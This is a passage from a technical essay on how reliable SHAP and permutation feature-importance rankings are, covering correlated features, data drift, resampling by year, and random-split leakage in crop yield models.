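*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much SHAP explanations differ between such models. The study trained XGBoost, three other tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. It kept only the test rows that all five models put in the same class, about 68% of the total, and compared SHAP rankings between pairs of models. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons the rank correlation was below 0.5, and in 76.8% the two models differed in at least one of their top three features.

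Explanations agreed more between two tree-based models (an average correlation of 0.68) than between a tree-based model and a linear one (0.42). On census data about income, the explanations for XGBoost gave the most weight to marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression gave the most weight to education, sex and age for the same people.

These figures overstate the problem for published rankings for two reasons. They describe single predictions, whose rankings vary more than rankings averaged over many rows. The models also differed slightly in average accuracy, which was 0.79 for logistic regression and 0.83 for XGBoost. Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model, partly because XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed would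 produce the same model.

How much models with nearly equal performance disagree about feature importance depends on the data and on how researchers generate the models. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train many models automatically, on 28 datasets. For each set of near-best models, they found the feature that the most models ranked near the top, and measured disagreement as the share of models that did not rank it there. Disagreement was close to zero for most datasets with AutoGluon and much higher with H2O. However, a score of zero requires agreement on only one feature, and they mostly used permutation importance, with a different measure for H2O's neural networks.

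Whether similar models agree on the top feature also depends on the explanation method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined 27 models of wine quality, from two model families, that performed about equally well. LIME gave them the same top feature on almost every test row, but SHAP's top features differed in about a tenth of comparisons.

SHAP importances usually become more stable with more data. Poiret and colleagues trained the three best models for each of five public datasets on samples of increasing size. The importances varied widely below 128 rows, and in most of the datasets the models' explanations converged as the samples grew. The most relevant exception is a German credit dataset, on which no model predicted well and the explanations did not settle. Crop data cover few seasons, so even a dataset with many rows may be closer to a small sample for the effects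 of weather.

### Correlated features in the wrong order

This disagreement arises partly because chance differences in training can decide which of two nearly identical features a model uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset and compared the SHAP ranks of tumour measurements with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The order of two such measurements flipped in 28% to 48% of cases, where 50% would mean the order was random. Each ranking correctly described its own model, but a study that reported only one would be presenting a chance result as a finding.

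Much weaker correlations can also cause errors. In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members writing in their own names, published *Explainability in machine learning*, which used simulated data so that they knew the true ranking of the features. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, with an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, typically at about 0.20 with a few stronger correlations, much as in credit data. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, explained each with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

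Every method recovered the order of the top ten features almost perfectly when the features were independent. When they were correlated, the median rank correlation with the true ranking typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Features among the true top three often dropped far down the list, and features with little or no effect moved up.

This result is striking because 50,000 rows should be plenty to estimate a weighted sum. Hooker and Mentch (2019) had earlier explained in *Please Stop Permuting Features* how flexible models can still go wrong. They simulated an outcome from ten features, five of which had a coefficient of 1, and measured permutation importance on 2,000 training rows. When all the features were independent, linear regression, random forests and neural networks ranked them correctly. When two of the five equal features had a correlation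 of 0.9, linear regression still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

The error comes from extrapolation. If two features rise and fall together, the training data contain no rows in which one is high and the other low. Shuffling one feature creates many such rows, and the model's predictions for them are unreliable. In a second simulation, only the first of two correlated features affected the outcome. A random forest's predictions correctly depended on only that feature where there were training data, but elsewhere they also changed with the second, so shuffling the second feature made it look important.

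Hooker and Mentch did not test SHAP, but interventional SHAP also uses predictions for unrealistic rows, so it can make the same error. This can happen even when the model has an excellent test score, because testing on rows with the usual correlations doesn't measure how the model behaves on rows without them.

### When an explanation ought to change

A critic of the transport test could argue that explanations should change when the world does. In case C, weather mattered until farmers installed irrigation. Each explanation is right for its own period, so a cosine of 0.45 between them does not mean either is wrong.

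SHAP importance can also change when the relationship between features and outcome stays the same. Rain, for example, should lose importance in a year when every district gets about the same amount. In an example from Mougan Navarro, the outcome is always x₁ + x₂ plus noise. In the training data x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and later the two ranges swap. The predictions have the same distribution as before. But if the training averages remain the reference and values are spread evenly over each range, the SHAP importance of each feature rises from 0.25 to 1. Using the later averages as the reference would bring it back to 0.25.

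A change in correlation can have a similar effect, as Mougan and colleagues show for observational SHAP. For the model x₁ + x₂ with standardised features and correlation ρ, the SHAP value of the first feature is

φ₁ = x₁ + (ρ/2)(x₁ − x₂)

The conditional SHAP value changes with the correlation ρ between the features, even if the model and the spread of each feature stay the same. The interventional value is x₁ whatever the correlation, so researchers who compare explanations across years need to know which version they are using.

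Some real rankings change in ways that fit this reply. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, income and employment status became more important for predicting loan defaults during economic downturns, while credit scores became less important. *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) compared SHAP rankings over 71 pairs of successive months. Rankings of operational features were stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.83, but rankings of weather features sometimes reversed. The distributions of the weather features changed in 85% of month-to-month comparisons, compared with 3% for the operational features, so the reversals don't necessarily mean that the algorithm was fragile.

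The same study also shows that feature rankings can change even when the data hardly does. A third group of features, based on how much traffic each connection had carried, had the steadiest distributions, with changes in only 1.4% of comparisons. But its rankings were highly unstable, which Bao and colleagues attribute largely to noise.

Retraining a model can also make an old explanation out of date. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied a detector that flags unusual card transactions, using an importance method designed for it instead of SHAP. Ozechi took the five features ranked highest in the original detector's explanation, replaced their values with typical ones and measured how much a retrained detector's scores changed. The change was 72% to 77% as large as when Ozechi replaced the top five features from the retrained detector's own explanation. Tests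 found no change in the relationship between the features and fraud, so an old explanation can become less accurate for the current model even without such a change.

Computing SHAP values for two years with one fixed model can make an explanation look more stable than it is. *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit risk, reports a correlation of 0.996 between its SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018, but cautions that this does not establish future stability. SHAP values are calculated without using actual outcomes, so finding out whether the causes of default have changed requires an explanation built from the later year's outcomes.

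Given this reply, low transport proves less, but explanations still need to be tested in later years. It can be true that rain mattered most between 2014 and 2018 even if that ranking never recurs, but a ranking that changes every year can't support a claim about what drives yields in general, whether the cause is noise or a real change. A plant breeder choosing hybrids for next season would also gain little from an explanation with a cosine of 0.01, however accurate it was for the past.

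An explanation can have high transport and still be wrong. If mean temperature drives the outcome but models rely on maximum temperature every year, the same wrong explanation will recur. Misranking caused by correlated features can last as long as the correlations do. Separating the effects of the two temperatures would take an experiment or a season in which they diverge.

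## Why a failing model's ranking can look plausible and stable

With yearly data, a wrong SHAP ranking is often both stable and plausible. It can change little when researchers refit the model, because every refit reuses the same few years, and it can fit what specialists already believe, because specialists chose the features. So stability and plausibility, which researchers often cite to defend a ranking, are not strong evidence that it is right.

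### Few years and many features

Suppose a researcher has 20 years of harvests and 30 features that vary only from year to year, such as national averages of rainfall or temperature. None of them has any real relation to yield. The researcher tests each feature's correlation with the yearly average yield at the 5% level, which with 20 years means looking for correlations beyond ±0.44. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one feature passes is

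1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

On average, 1.5 features pass. A model trained on these data will probably use them, so they will have high SHAP importance. Real weather features are correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one passes but makes it more likely that several related ones pass together. A reader could easily think that these related features corroborate each other.

Adding regions doesn't help, because each feature still has only 20 distinct values however many rows there are. A test that treats the rows as independent even makes matters worse. It understates the variance of a yearly feature's estimated effect by a factor of

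1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of regions and ρ is the share of the variance in yields that all regions have in common in a given year. Asif and colleagues also analysed wheat yields from 36 districts of Punjab over 13 seasons. District averages explained 85.4% of the variance, and adding the season raised this to 91.5%, so the season accounted for about 42% of what the district averages had left unexplained. With ρ = 0.42 the factor is 15.7, and an unrelated seasonal feature would pass the 5% test about 60% of the time.

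Refitting the model rarely reveals such an accident. A new random seed changes some choices made during training but not the data. Random folds and ordinary bootstraps (samples of the original size, drawn with replacement) change which rows the model is trained on, but nearly always include every year. The alternative is to resample whole years, so that each draw adds all the rows from one year.

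The table compares the two kinds of bootstrap for 20 years and 100 regions, with yields varying as much between regions in one year as the yearly average varies over time. Two unrelated features happen to have correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 with the yearly average yield. In a linear model with uncorrelated features whose values are distributed alike, SHAP importance ranks them in the same order.

| | Resampling rows | Resampling whole years |
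|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given year is missing from the sample | Below 10⁻⁴⁴ | 36% |
| Typical change in the correlation of 0.5 | About 0.02 | About 0.17 |
| Chance that the two features swap places | About 0.1% | About 36% |

A researcher who resamples rows would conclude that the order is settled. Resampling years shows that the data barely determine it.

Even so, resampling years can miss a chance correlation. A correlation of 0.5 is about three times its typical change of 0.17 between resamples, so the feature would stay positively correlated with yield in nearly every resample. It stood out because its correlation was among the strongest of 30 in these 20 years, and the resamples draw on the same years, so they can't reveal that its expected correlation in new years is zero.

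The Punjab study is a real example, although Asif and colleagues resampled whole years to assess prediction errors, not feature rankings. Adding pesticide use to a simple trend reduced the leave-one-year-out error by 0.085 tonnes per hectare, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.117. But the pesticide figures fall by exactly 989.2 tonnes every year from 2001 to 2013, which suggests that someone filled them in by formula. Using the calendar year instead of pesticide use gave a similar gain of 0.070. On a longer table from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, with a different pesticide series, the gain was only 0.021 and its interval included zero. Pesticide use was a proxy for the date throughout the original data, so resampling those years could not reveal the problem.

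### Why different algorithms agree

XGBoost, random forests and neural networks are all trained to reduce error on the same rows. If rainfall happened to be high in the good years, each can reduce its error by using rainfall. Similar importances across algorithms, such as those Baatz found for XGBoost and random forests, are therefore evidence that the ranking isn't a quirk of one algorithm, but it could still reflect a coincidence in the training data.

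Averaging over many models has the same limitation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, simulated data with groups of highly correlated features, then combined seven datasets with seven sets of random seeds. They measured how much of the variation in SHAP importance came from the datasets and how much came from the seeds.

| Source of variation | One tuned XGBoost model | Average over a varied set of models |
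|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.6% | 16.2% |
| Dataset | 37.6% | 73.6% |
| Remainder | 21.8% | 10.2% |

Averaging removed most of the variation due to the choice of model, so the remaining variation came mainly from the data. Caraker and colleagues could measure this remaining variation because they could simulate as many new datasets as they liked. A crop researcher has only one record of the past 20 years. Training more models on that record reduces the variation due to model choice but doesn't measure the variation due to the data.

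Different models' SHAP rankings can also look more alike than they are. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models on 47 features to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air. Correlations between the models' full SHAP rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, mostly because many of the same features had little importance in each model. For the top five features, the average overlap (the number in both lists divided by the number in either) was only 0.44, about what two lists score when they share three of their five features. Some pairs of models shared all five and others only one.

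### High SHAP importance for uninformative features

Some errors recur even in new data because they come from the algorithm. In *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, Loecher (2023) simulated datasets of 120 rows with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, which had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one version no feature affected the outcome, and in another only the two-category feature did. Loecher fitted a random forest 100 times in each version. SHAP gave too much importance to the uninformative features with many distinct values, which distorted the ranking when only the two-category feature mattered. A tree has more places to split a feature with many values, so it is more likely to find a split that fits the training rows by chance.

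To detect the problem, Loecher proposes a check with three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts and fit a separate forest to each.
2. Compute SHAP values for the rows of one part twice, using the forest trained on those rows (in-sample) and the forest trained on the other part (out-of-sample).
3. For each feature, measure how closely the two sets of SHAP values agree.

In a simulation with 240 rows and a stronger effect, the squared correlation between the two sets was 0.91 for the informative feature and between 0.004 and 0.05 for the four noise features. The two forests had learned nearly the same pattern for the informative feature and almost unrelated patterns for the noise features.

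Loecher then used the relation between the two sets to shrink the SHAP values of features that failed the check. In a test with 50 features, five of which affected the outcome, ordinary SHAP importance ranked a randomly chosen relevant feature above a randomly chosen irrelevant one 66% of the time. The figure was 89% for the shrunken values and 65% for permutation importance.

Loecher calls the underlying problem "interpretational overfitting". Including a noise feature may reduce a model's accuracy only slightly yet badly distort its explanation, so a good test score is weak evidence that the explanation is reliable. Loecher adds that the distortion is an error only if the goal is to learn about the data rather than the forest.

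For crop data, the check would have to give each forest different years. If the rows were split at random, both forests would train on the same wet years with good harvests, learn the same accidental association between rainfall and yield, and produce matching SHAP values for rainfall.

### Stability, accuracy and faithfulness

Stability would still be useful indirect evidence if stable rankings usually came from accurate models. Gan, Zikry and Allen looked for this link in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025). They applied 14 importance measures, including Shapley values, to 100 random splits of each dataset. For each measure, they compared the consistency of the top-ranked features with the accuracy of the predictions.

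Within a dataset, the more accurate methods did not generally have more stable rankings. Only two datasets showed a significant trend, and in one of them the cause was a group of neural networks with low accuracy and unstable rankings. Across datasets, no method showed a significant association between accuracy and stability, but the comparison could have missed a moderate one. It included 13 regression datasets, and if the correction for multiple testing covered all 14 measures, only a correlation above about 0.74 would have been significant. The results give no support for inferring accuracy from stability or the reverse, though they don't prove that the two are unrelated.

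The same study found stable errors in a different task, where algorithms group cases without being told the right answer. On breast cancer data reduced to a few dimensions, every method scored zero for recovering the known groups, yet the groupings were moderately consistent between runs. Gan and colleagues treat stability as necessary for a reliable interpretation, but not as proof of one.

Caraker and colleagues also found that when features within a group had a correlation of 0.9, random forests' full rankings were as stable as those from averaged XGBoost models (0.978 against 0.977). But the forests' prediction error was much larger (0.957 against 0.591), and their top five features varied far more between runs. Caraker and colleagues caution that when the individual models are inaccurate, a stable consensus "may converge to an incorrect ranking".

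A stable ranking may not describe the model well. Researchers often test a ranking's faithfulness to the model by removing the top-ranked inputs and measuring how much the output degrades. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) compared stability and faithfulness using data on 590,540 online transactions. The study ranked inputs by SHAP on 30 random samples of 200 test transactions and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings.

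| Model | Kendall's W | Loss after removing top 5 inputs | Top 10 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 1.000 | 0.061 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| XGBoost | 0.991 | 0.193 | 0.260 | 0.288 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.496 | 0.553 | 0.067 | 0.133 |

The graph network had the most stable ranking but scored lower on faithfulness than XGBoost at every step. However, Uddin and Aziz warn against comparing these scores directly. The graph network's ranking covers 64 internal variables instead of the original features, and its score measures the fall in predicted probability, whereas the other models' scores measure the fall in AUC. The LSTM's scores are also erratic. Removing ten inputs lowered its AUC far less than removing five.

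The W of 1.000 is easier to achieve than it looks, because Uddin and Aziz resampled only the test transactions and kept each fitted model fixed. It shows that 200 transactions are enough to estimate one model's ranking, but not that the ranking would stay the same if the model were retrained. Uddin and Aziz still treat W values above 0.7 as suitable for the documentation that US bank regulators require.

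A theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a more general reason why stability can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose features A and B are nearly interchangeable, and two equally good models exist, one relying more on A and the other more on B. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, so it changes if retraining produces the other model. A ranking that always puts A first is stable but wrong about the second model. A ranking can be both stable and faithful only if it leaves the pair unranked.

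### Why most rankings look plausible

Experts often remove implausible features before a model ranks them. *Forecasting Corn Yield with Machine Learning Ensembles* (2020) started with 597 variables and used expert knowledge to cut them to 383, for example by dropping the weather after harvest and before planting. It then kept the 80 with the highest permutation importance in a random forest and removed near-duplicates. This is a sensible way to limit overfitting, but it means the top-ranked variables will be ones an expert has already accepted as relevant to corn.

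Specialists can also explain many different orders of the same features. An agronomist can say that rain ranks first because water limits growth, or that hot days rank first because heat damages pollen. If rain raises the predicted yield, the agronomist can say it relieved a drought, and if rain lowers it, that the fields flooded or disease spread. These effects all occur somewhere, so an agronomist can explain almost any result.

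Balfaqih and Arief report replacing one explanation of their SHAP values with another. The values pushed predictions towards road or sea transport for a cluster of countries in southern and eastern Africa, and towards air for Nigeria and Vietnam. They tested port access, which seemed an obvious explanation, but landlocked and coastal countries did not differ significantly (p = 0.45). They then suggested road corridors, port congestion and security as a more plausible explanation. This may well be right, and they make no causal claim, but they had no data on corridors to test it. If they had not tested port access, it might have seemed just as convincing.

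In the Punjab study, pesticide use and nitrogen led the XGBoost model's permutation ranking on a random test set. The pesticide column mostly tracked the date, and nitrogen only identified the crop, because it had one fixed value for wheat and another for maize. The ranking still looked plausible because both columns were named after farm inputs that most readers would expect to matter.

Loecher gives an example from a model of survival on the *Titanic*, in which the passenger's ID number had the second-largest SHAP value for one passenger, well ahead of ticket class. Shuffling the ID numbers barely changed the spread of their SHAP values, which confirms that they carried no information. Anyone would question the importance of an ID number, but an equally uninformative column called "humidity in week 23" in a crop dataset would not raise the same suspicion, because its name sounds relevant.

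### What instability shows

Stability has a stronger defence when the rows are independent. A bootstrap then imitates a fresh sample from the same population, and a feature that a model picked up by chance tends to drop out. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, simulated 600 rows with 1,000 features, of which only ten carried a signal. A single SHAP run gave zero importance to four of the ten, including the strongest. Xiang and colleagues then refitted the model on 1,000 bootstrap samples and scored each feature by

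RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m² / s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature has no importance, m is its median importance in the other runs and s is the standard deviation over all runs. This score put the strongest signal first and eight of the ten among the top 12. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) similarly reports that selecting features by their stability leads to fewer false selections with the lasso.

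With yearly data, the same score can be high for a feature whose correlation is accidental. If the unrelated feature's correlation of 0.5 stands in for its importance, resampling rows gives s = 0.02 and a score of 0.5²/0.02 = 12.5, while resampling years gives s = 0.17 and a score of about 1.5.

Instability in a ranking is more informative than stability. Xiang and colleagues trained models on gene measurements from 72 leukaemia patients, and the models from three different data splits all classified perfectly but had different top genes. A laboratory that followed up the top genes from one split would be spending money on a partly arbitrary list. *The Attribution Impossibility* found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In one test in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the top feature for a single prediction stayed first about 96% of the time on two datasets but only 70% of the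 time on a third.

Some invented probabilities show why stability and instability carry different weight. Suppose a reader thinks a ranking is as likely to be right as wrong, that 90% of right rankings are stable, and that 60% of wrong ones are too. Then

P(right, given stable) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

P(right, given unstable) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%

A stable ranking raises the reader's confidence that it is right only from 50% to 60%, while an unstable one lowers that confidence to 20%. The more often wrong rankings are stable, the less stability raises confidence, and resampling rows from the same few years makes stable wrong rankings common. Similarly, if 90% of right rankings and 80% of wrong ones look plausible, a plausible ranking raises confidence only from 50% to 53%, while an implausible one lowers it to 33%.

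If correlated features such as June rainfall and June humidity keep swapping places, their order means little, but the pair may still matter a great deal. *Cluster Stability Selection* warns that ordinary stability selection can miss important features in such groups, and recommends assessing them as a group. This discards only the order, which the data can't settle, and keeps the rest of the result.

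## How the choice of test data hides the failure and alters the ranking

If stability and plausibility are weak evidence for a ranking, the test score matters more, and many researchers still get that score from a random split. With yearly data, a random split can give a high score to a model that can't predict a new year, because test rows share their years with training rows and because lasting differences between places can dominate the score. Holding out whole years solves only the first problem, and it doesn't necessarily improve the feature ranking.

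### Rows from the same year in training and test data

Suppose a dataset contains 20 years of yield anomalies for 100 regions, with a variance of 1. Half of that variance comes from shocks that all regions share in a given year, such as a drought, and the other half is local. The only feature is national humidity, which has a different value each year and no effect on yields.

A flexible model can still use humidity to tell the years apart. After a random split with 80% of the rows in training, the model has about 80 rows from each year, enough to learn the shared shock almost exactly. On test rows from the same years, only the local half of the variance remains as error. In a new year, the model predicts the shock of whichever training year had the most similar humidity. That shock is unrelated to the new one, so the mean squared error is the local variance plus the variances of both shocks,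 or 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5.

| | Random test rows | New years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| R² | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Permutation importance of humidity | About 1 | 0 |
| SHAP importance of humidity | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Shuffling humidity among the random test rows gives most of them the shock of the wrong year, so the error rises to about 1.5. In new years the predicted shock is already wrong, so shuffling makes no difference on average. SHAP importance is the average size of the predicted shock, which is about 0.80 × √0.5 = 0.56 for both the random test rows and the new years if the shocks are normally distributed. With a random split, the researcher would see a decent score, and both measures would rate an irrelevant feature as important.

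Permutation importance exposes the mistake only if the test set contains several whole years. In a test set of one year, every row has the same national humidity, so shuffling it changes nothing. Leave-one-year-out validation with shuffling inside each fold therefore gives zero importance to every national feature, including any that affect the harvest.

### The Punjab table

In the Punjab study, test rows shared harvests as well as years with the training rows, because the faulty merge had entered every harvest nine times. Asif and colleagues traced the duplication to a temperature file with nine readings per year. Their 414 rows held only 46 distinct observations, one per year for each of two crops over 23 years.

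Holding out whole years lowered XGBoost's R² from 0.994 to −0.20 and a random forest's from 0.965 to −0.06. A support vector machine's R² fell only from 0.36 to 0.26. This model fits smoother curves, so it could not memorise individual harvests as easily, and its R² was low even before whole years were held out.

Merging the copies into one row per harvest reduced XGBoost's score on a random split to 0.54, so the copying explains most of the inflation. It also raised the score on held-out years from −0.20 to 0.24, so the copies had made the model worse at predicting those years, perhaps because the trees were fitting differences between nine temperature readings that were all paired with the same yield.

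The study then compared three ways of testing on the 46 distinct observations.

| R² | Random split | Leave-one-year-out | Forward validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past average of each crop | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.87 |
| Linear trend for each crop | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost without calendar year | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.40 |
| XGBoost with calendar year | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Random forest with calendar year | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

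A straight line through each crop's past yields beat every model that did not have the year as a feature. In leave-one-year-out validation, the line's typical error was 0.24 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.59 to 0.74 for those models. On the longer table from the Food and Agriculture Organization, which runs from 1990 to 2024, the line's error was 0.29, compared with 0.84 to 1.06 for the models without the year.

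The study uses SHAP charts to explain single predictions but has no SHAP ranking. Its only ranking is based on permutation importance, with pesticide use and nitrogen at the top. Pesticide use is a proxy for the year and nitrogen for the crop, so together they identify a harvest. The training data contains copies of that harvest, which lets the model look up the yield. Shuffling either column breaks this lookup, which is why both appear so important.

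Nitrogen's place in the ranking is also partly arbitrary. Asif and colleagues had no leaf photographs to match the yields, so they calculated the table's leaf-health score from the nutrient totals. Like nitrogen, the score has one value for wheat and another for maize, so the two columns contain the same information. Yet shuffling nitrogen greatly increased the model's error, while shuffling the leaf score had no effect.

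The SHAP charts have the same weakness. The model's training data contain only two nitrogen values, so its trees can only split between them. Users of the application can set nitrogen anywhere from 0 to 140. If they move it past the split, the prediction may jump, and the chart will show a difference between wheat and maize as an effect of nitrogen.

### Filling gaps and forecasting

Even when researchers hold out whole years, the result depends on whether the model was trained on later ones. With calendar year as a feature, the Punjab random forest had a leave-one-year-out error of 0.14 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.24 for the linear trend. In forward validation, the errors were about the same, at 0.33 for the forest and 0.32 for the trend. Maize yields rose in a step between 2002 and 2005, and a forest can learn a step if it has data from both sides. When forecasting, it has data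 only from before the step, so its predictions stay near the level of the last training years. Leave-one-year-out validation therefore supports the claim that the forest describes past yields better than a straight line does, but not that it forecasts better.

*Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* describes a similar reversal in Sierra Leone. An early version of its analysis had an R² of 0.96 with a random split and features from the same year as the harvest, including total cereal yield. Rice makes up about nine tenths of the country's cereals, so total cereal yield had a correlation of 0.998 with the rice yield the model was meant to predict.

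The final version used forward validation and limited crop statistics to those from earlier years. No model trained on those statistics beat the persistence forecast, which had an error of 428 kilograms per hectare. XGBoost trained only on climate features beat it, with an error of 284 and an R² of 0.54. Adding 35 crop statistics to the climate features raised the error to 458, probably because each model was trained on fewer than 25 years of data.

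The climate model's SHAP ranking puts rainfall in May and June first. The forward test gives this ranking better support than any from the early version could have had, but the test consisted of seven forecasts, and one was badly wrong. In 2018 the rice yield collapsed to 786 kilograms per hectare, and the climate model predicted 1,391, a larger error than the persistence forecast's. The Sierra Leone study attributes the collapse to institutional problems, including poor access to fertiliser, that can't be seen in climate data.

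### How much a random split usually flatters a model

The Punjab and Sierra Leone scores fell so far because of copied rows and near-copies of the target, which most datasets don't have. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured several kinds of leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model, across 2,047 classification datasets. In a separate experiment comparing random and time-based tests, ignoring time inflated the AUC by only 0.023 on average in datasets that changed over time, and hardly at all in the others. Choosing the best of several models by their test scores inflated it more, by 0.040. Copied rows helped models that memorise easily, such as decision trees, much more than simple ones, which fits the pattern in Punjab.

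*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) also found a small gap. Shuffled validation gave an error of 11.02%, while three time-aware methods gave between 11.61% and 11.69%. Shuffled validation understated the error mainly when the features included daily or lagged values that neighbouring hours share. With only weather features, the errors from all four methods were within 0.25 percentage points of each other.

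An average over many datasets is a poor guide to a crop model with 20 seasons of data, because the effect of the split depends on how much the test rows have in common with the training rows. Random splits can also hide failure in new places. In *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, models of African maize yields had an R² between 0.17 and 0.30 on random splits, but every model's R² was below zero on countries left out of training.

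Small differences in total error can also hide a large loss of skill. The table shows errors, in tonnes per hectare, on the Punjab study's separate panel of wheat yields in 36 districts. XGBoost had only the district and the season number as features.

| | Random split | Whole seasons held out |
|---|---|---|
| District's past average | 0.263 | 0.261 |
| XGBoost | 0.240 | 0.258 |
| XGBoost's advantage | 0.023 | 0.003 |

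Asif and colleagues conclude from the similarity of the two columns that the random split did not inflate the scores. That is true of the district average, which can't use information about the season. But with a random split, XGBoost can learn from other districts whether a season was good, and it loses almost all of its advantage over the district average when it has to predict an unseen season. The loss is hard to notice because most of the variation in yields is between districts, and both methods predict that part well.

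### When differences between regions dominate the score

Suppose the average yields of different regions have a variance of 9, and each region's yield varies around its own average from year to year with a variance of 1. A model that predicts only the regional averages has a mean squared error of 1, so

pooled R² = 1 − 1/(9 + 1) = 0.9

A model that predicts only each region's average always predicts an anomaly of zero, so its R² on the anomalies is 0. Its pooled score stays at 0.9 even when whole years are held out, because the regional averages stay the same in new years. Perfect knowledge of the weather could raise that score only to 1.

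A model can even get the effect of the weather backwards and still score well. Suppose that normal rainfall differs between regions with a standard deviation of 300 mm, and that wetter regions yield an extra 0.01 tonnes per hectare for each millimetre because they also have better soil. Within a region, rainfall varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 100 mm, and each extra millimetre lowers the yield by 0.01 because fields flood. The regional and yearly variances are again 9 and 1. If rainfall is the only feature, a least-squares line through all the rows has a slope of

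(0.01 × 300² − 0.01 × 100²) / (300² + 100²) = 0.008

| | All yields together | Anomalies only |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 10 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 0.36 + 3.24 = 3.6 | 3.24 |
| R² | 0.64 | −2.24 |

The error of 3.24 occurs because the model predicts a gain of 0.008 for each extra millimetre in a wet year, when the real effect is a loss of 0.01. The remaining 0.36 comes from the model slightly underestimating the differences between regions. These scores are the same for new years as for old ones.

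A SHAP chart of this model shows that more rain raises the predicted yield, with an importance of about 2 tonnes per hectare. This describes the model correctly and matches the difference between wet and dry regions. But a farmer who used the chart to judge whether a wet spring will help this year's crop would reach the opposite of the correct conclusion, and neither the pooled R² nor a test on whole held-out years would reveal the error.

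### Skill across places and across years

Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting*, measured how far this happens in practice. They used CY-Bench, a collection of maize yields from 36 countries and wheat yields from 27, covering more than 12,000 regions. They trained each model separately for each country and tested it forward in time on the last five years of data. Besides the overall R², they calculated three correlations between observed and predicted yields:

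- *Spatial skill* compares regions within one year, using the median over the test years.
- *Temporal skill* compares years within one region, using the median over the regions.
- *Anomaly skill* pools all regions and years after subtracting each region's observed average from both the observed and the predicted yields.

The table gives medians across countries. The trend baseline extends each region's recent trend, or uses its past average if there is no clear trend. LPJmL simulates crop growth from daily weather. TabICL and TabDPT are models pretrained on many unrelated tables.

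| | Overall R² | Spatial | Temporal | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maize** | | | | |
| Trend baseline | 0.18 | 0.71 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| LPJmL | −0.31 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| TabICL | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| **Wheat** | | | | |
| Trend baseline | 0.03 | 0.73 | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| LPJmL | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
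| TabDPT | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Every method predicted differences between regions much better than differences between years. For maize, the trend baseline had almost as much spatial skill as the random forest, although it uses no weather data. LPJmL had the lowest overall R² for maize but the highest temporal and anomaly skill for wheat, so ranking methods by overall accuracy can put the one that best follows the weather near the bottom.

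The trend baseline's negative correlations look worse than they are. Suppose yields vary independently around a fixed average and the forecast is the mean of all past years, which is close to the best possible forecast. An unusually good year raises the next forecast slightly, but the next harvest will probably be smaller. With a long history and two test years, the forecast and the harvest move in opposite directions three times out of four. A method that cannot predict which years will be good or bad can therefore have a clearly negative temporal correlation, so a correlation of zero is already better than no skill.

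The best learned model had a lower error than the best baseline (the trend, the past average or LPJmL) in 26 of the 36 maize countries and 21 of the 27 wheat countries. The median reductions in error were 8.8% for maize and 11.9% for wheat. Choosing the best model for each country after the test probably overstates the improvement, since Kallenberg and colleagues trained 16 learned models. But the gains in temporal and anomaly skill over the trend were statistically significant for both crops, so the models do learn something about the weather.

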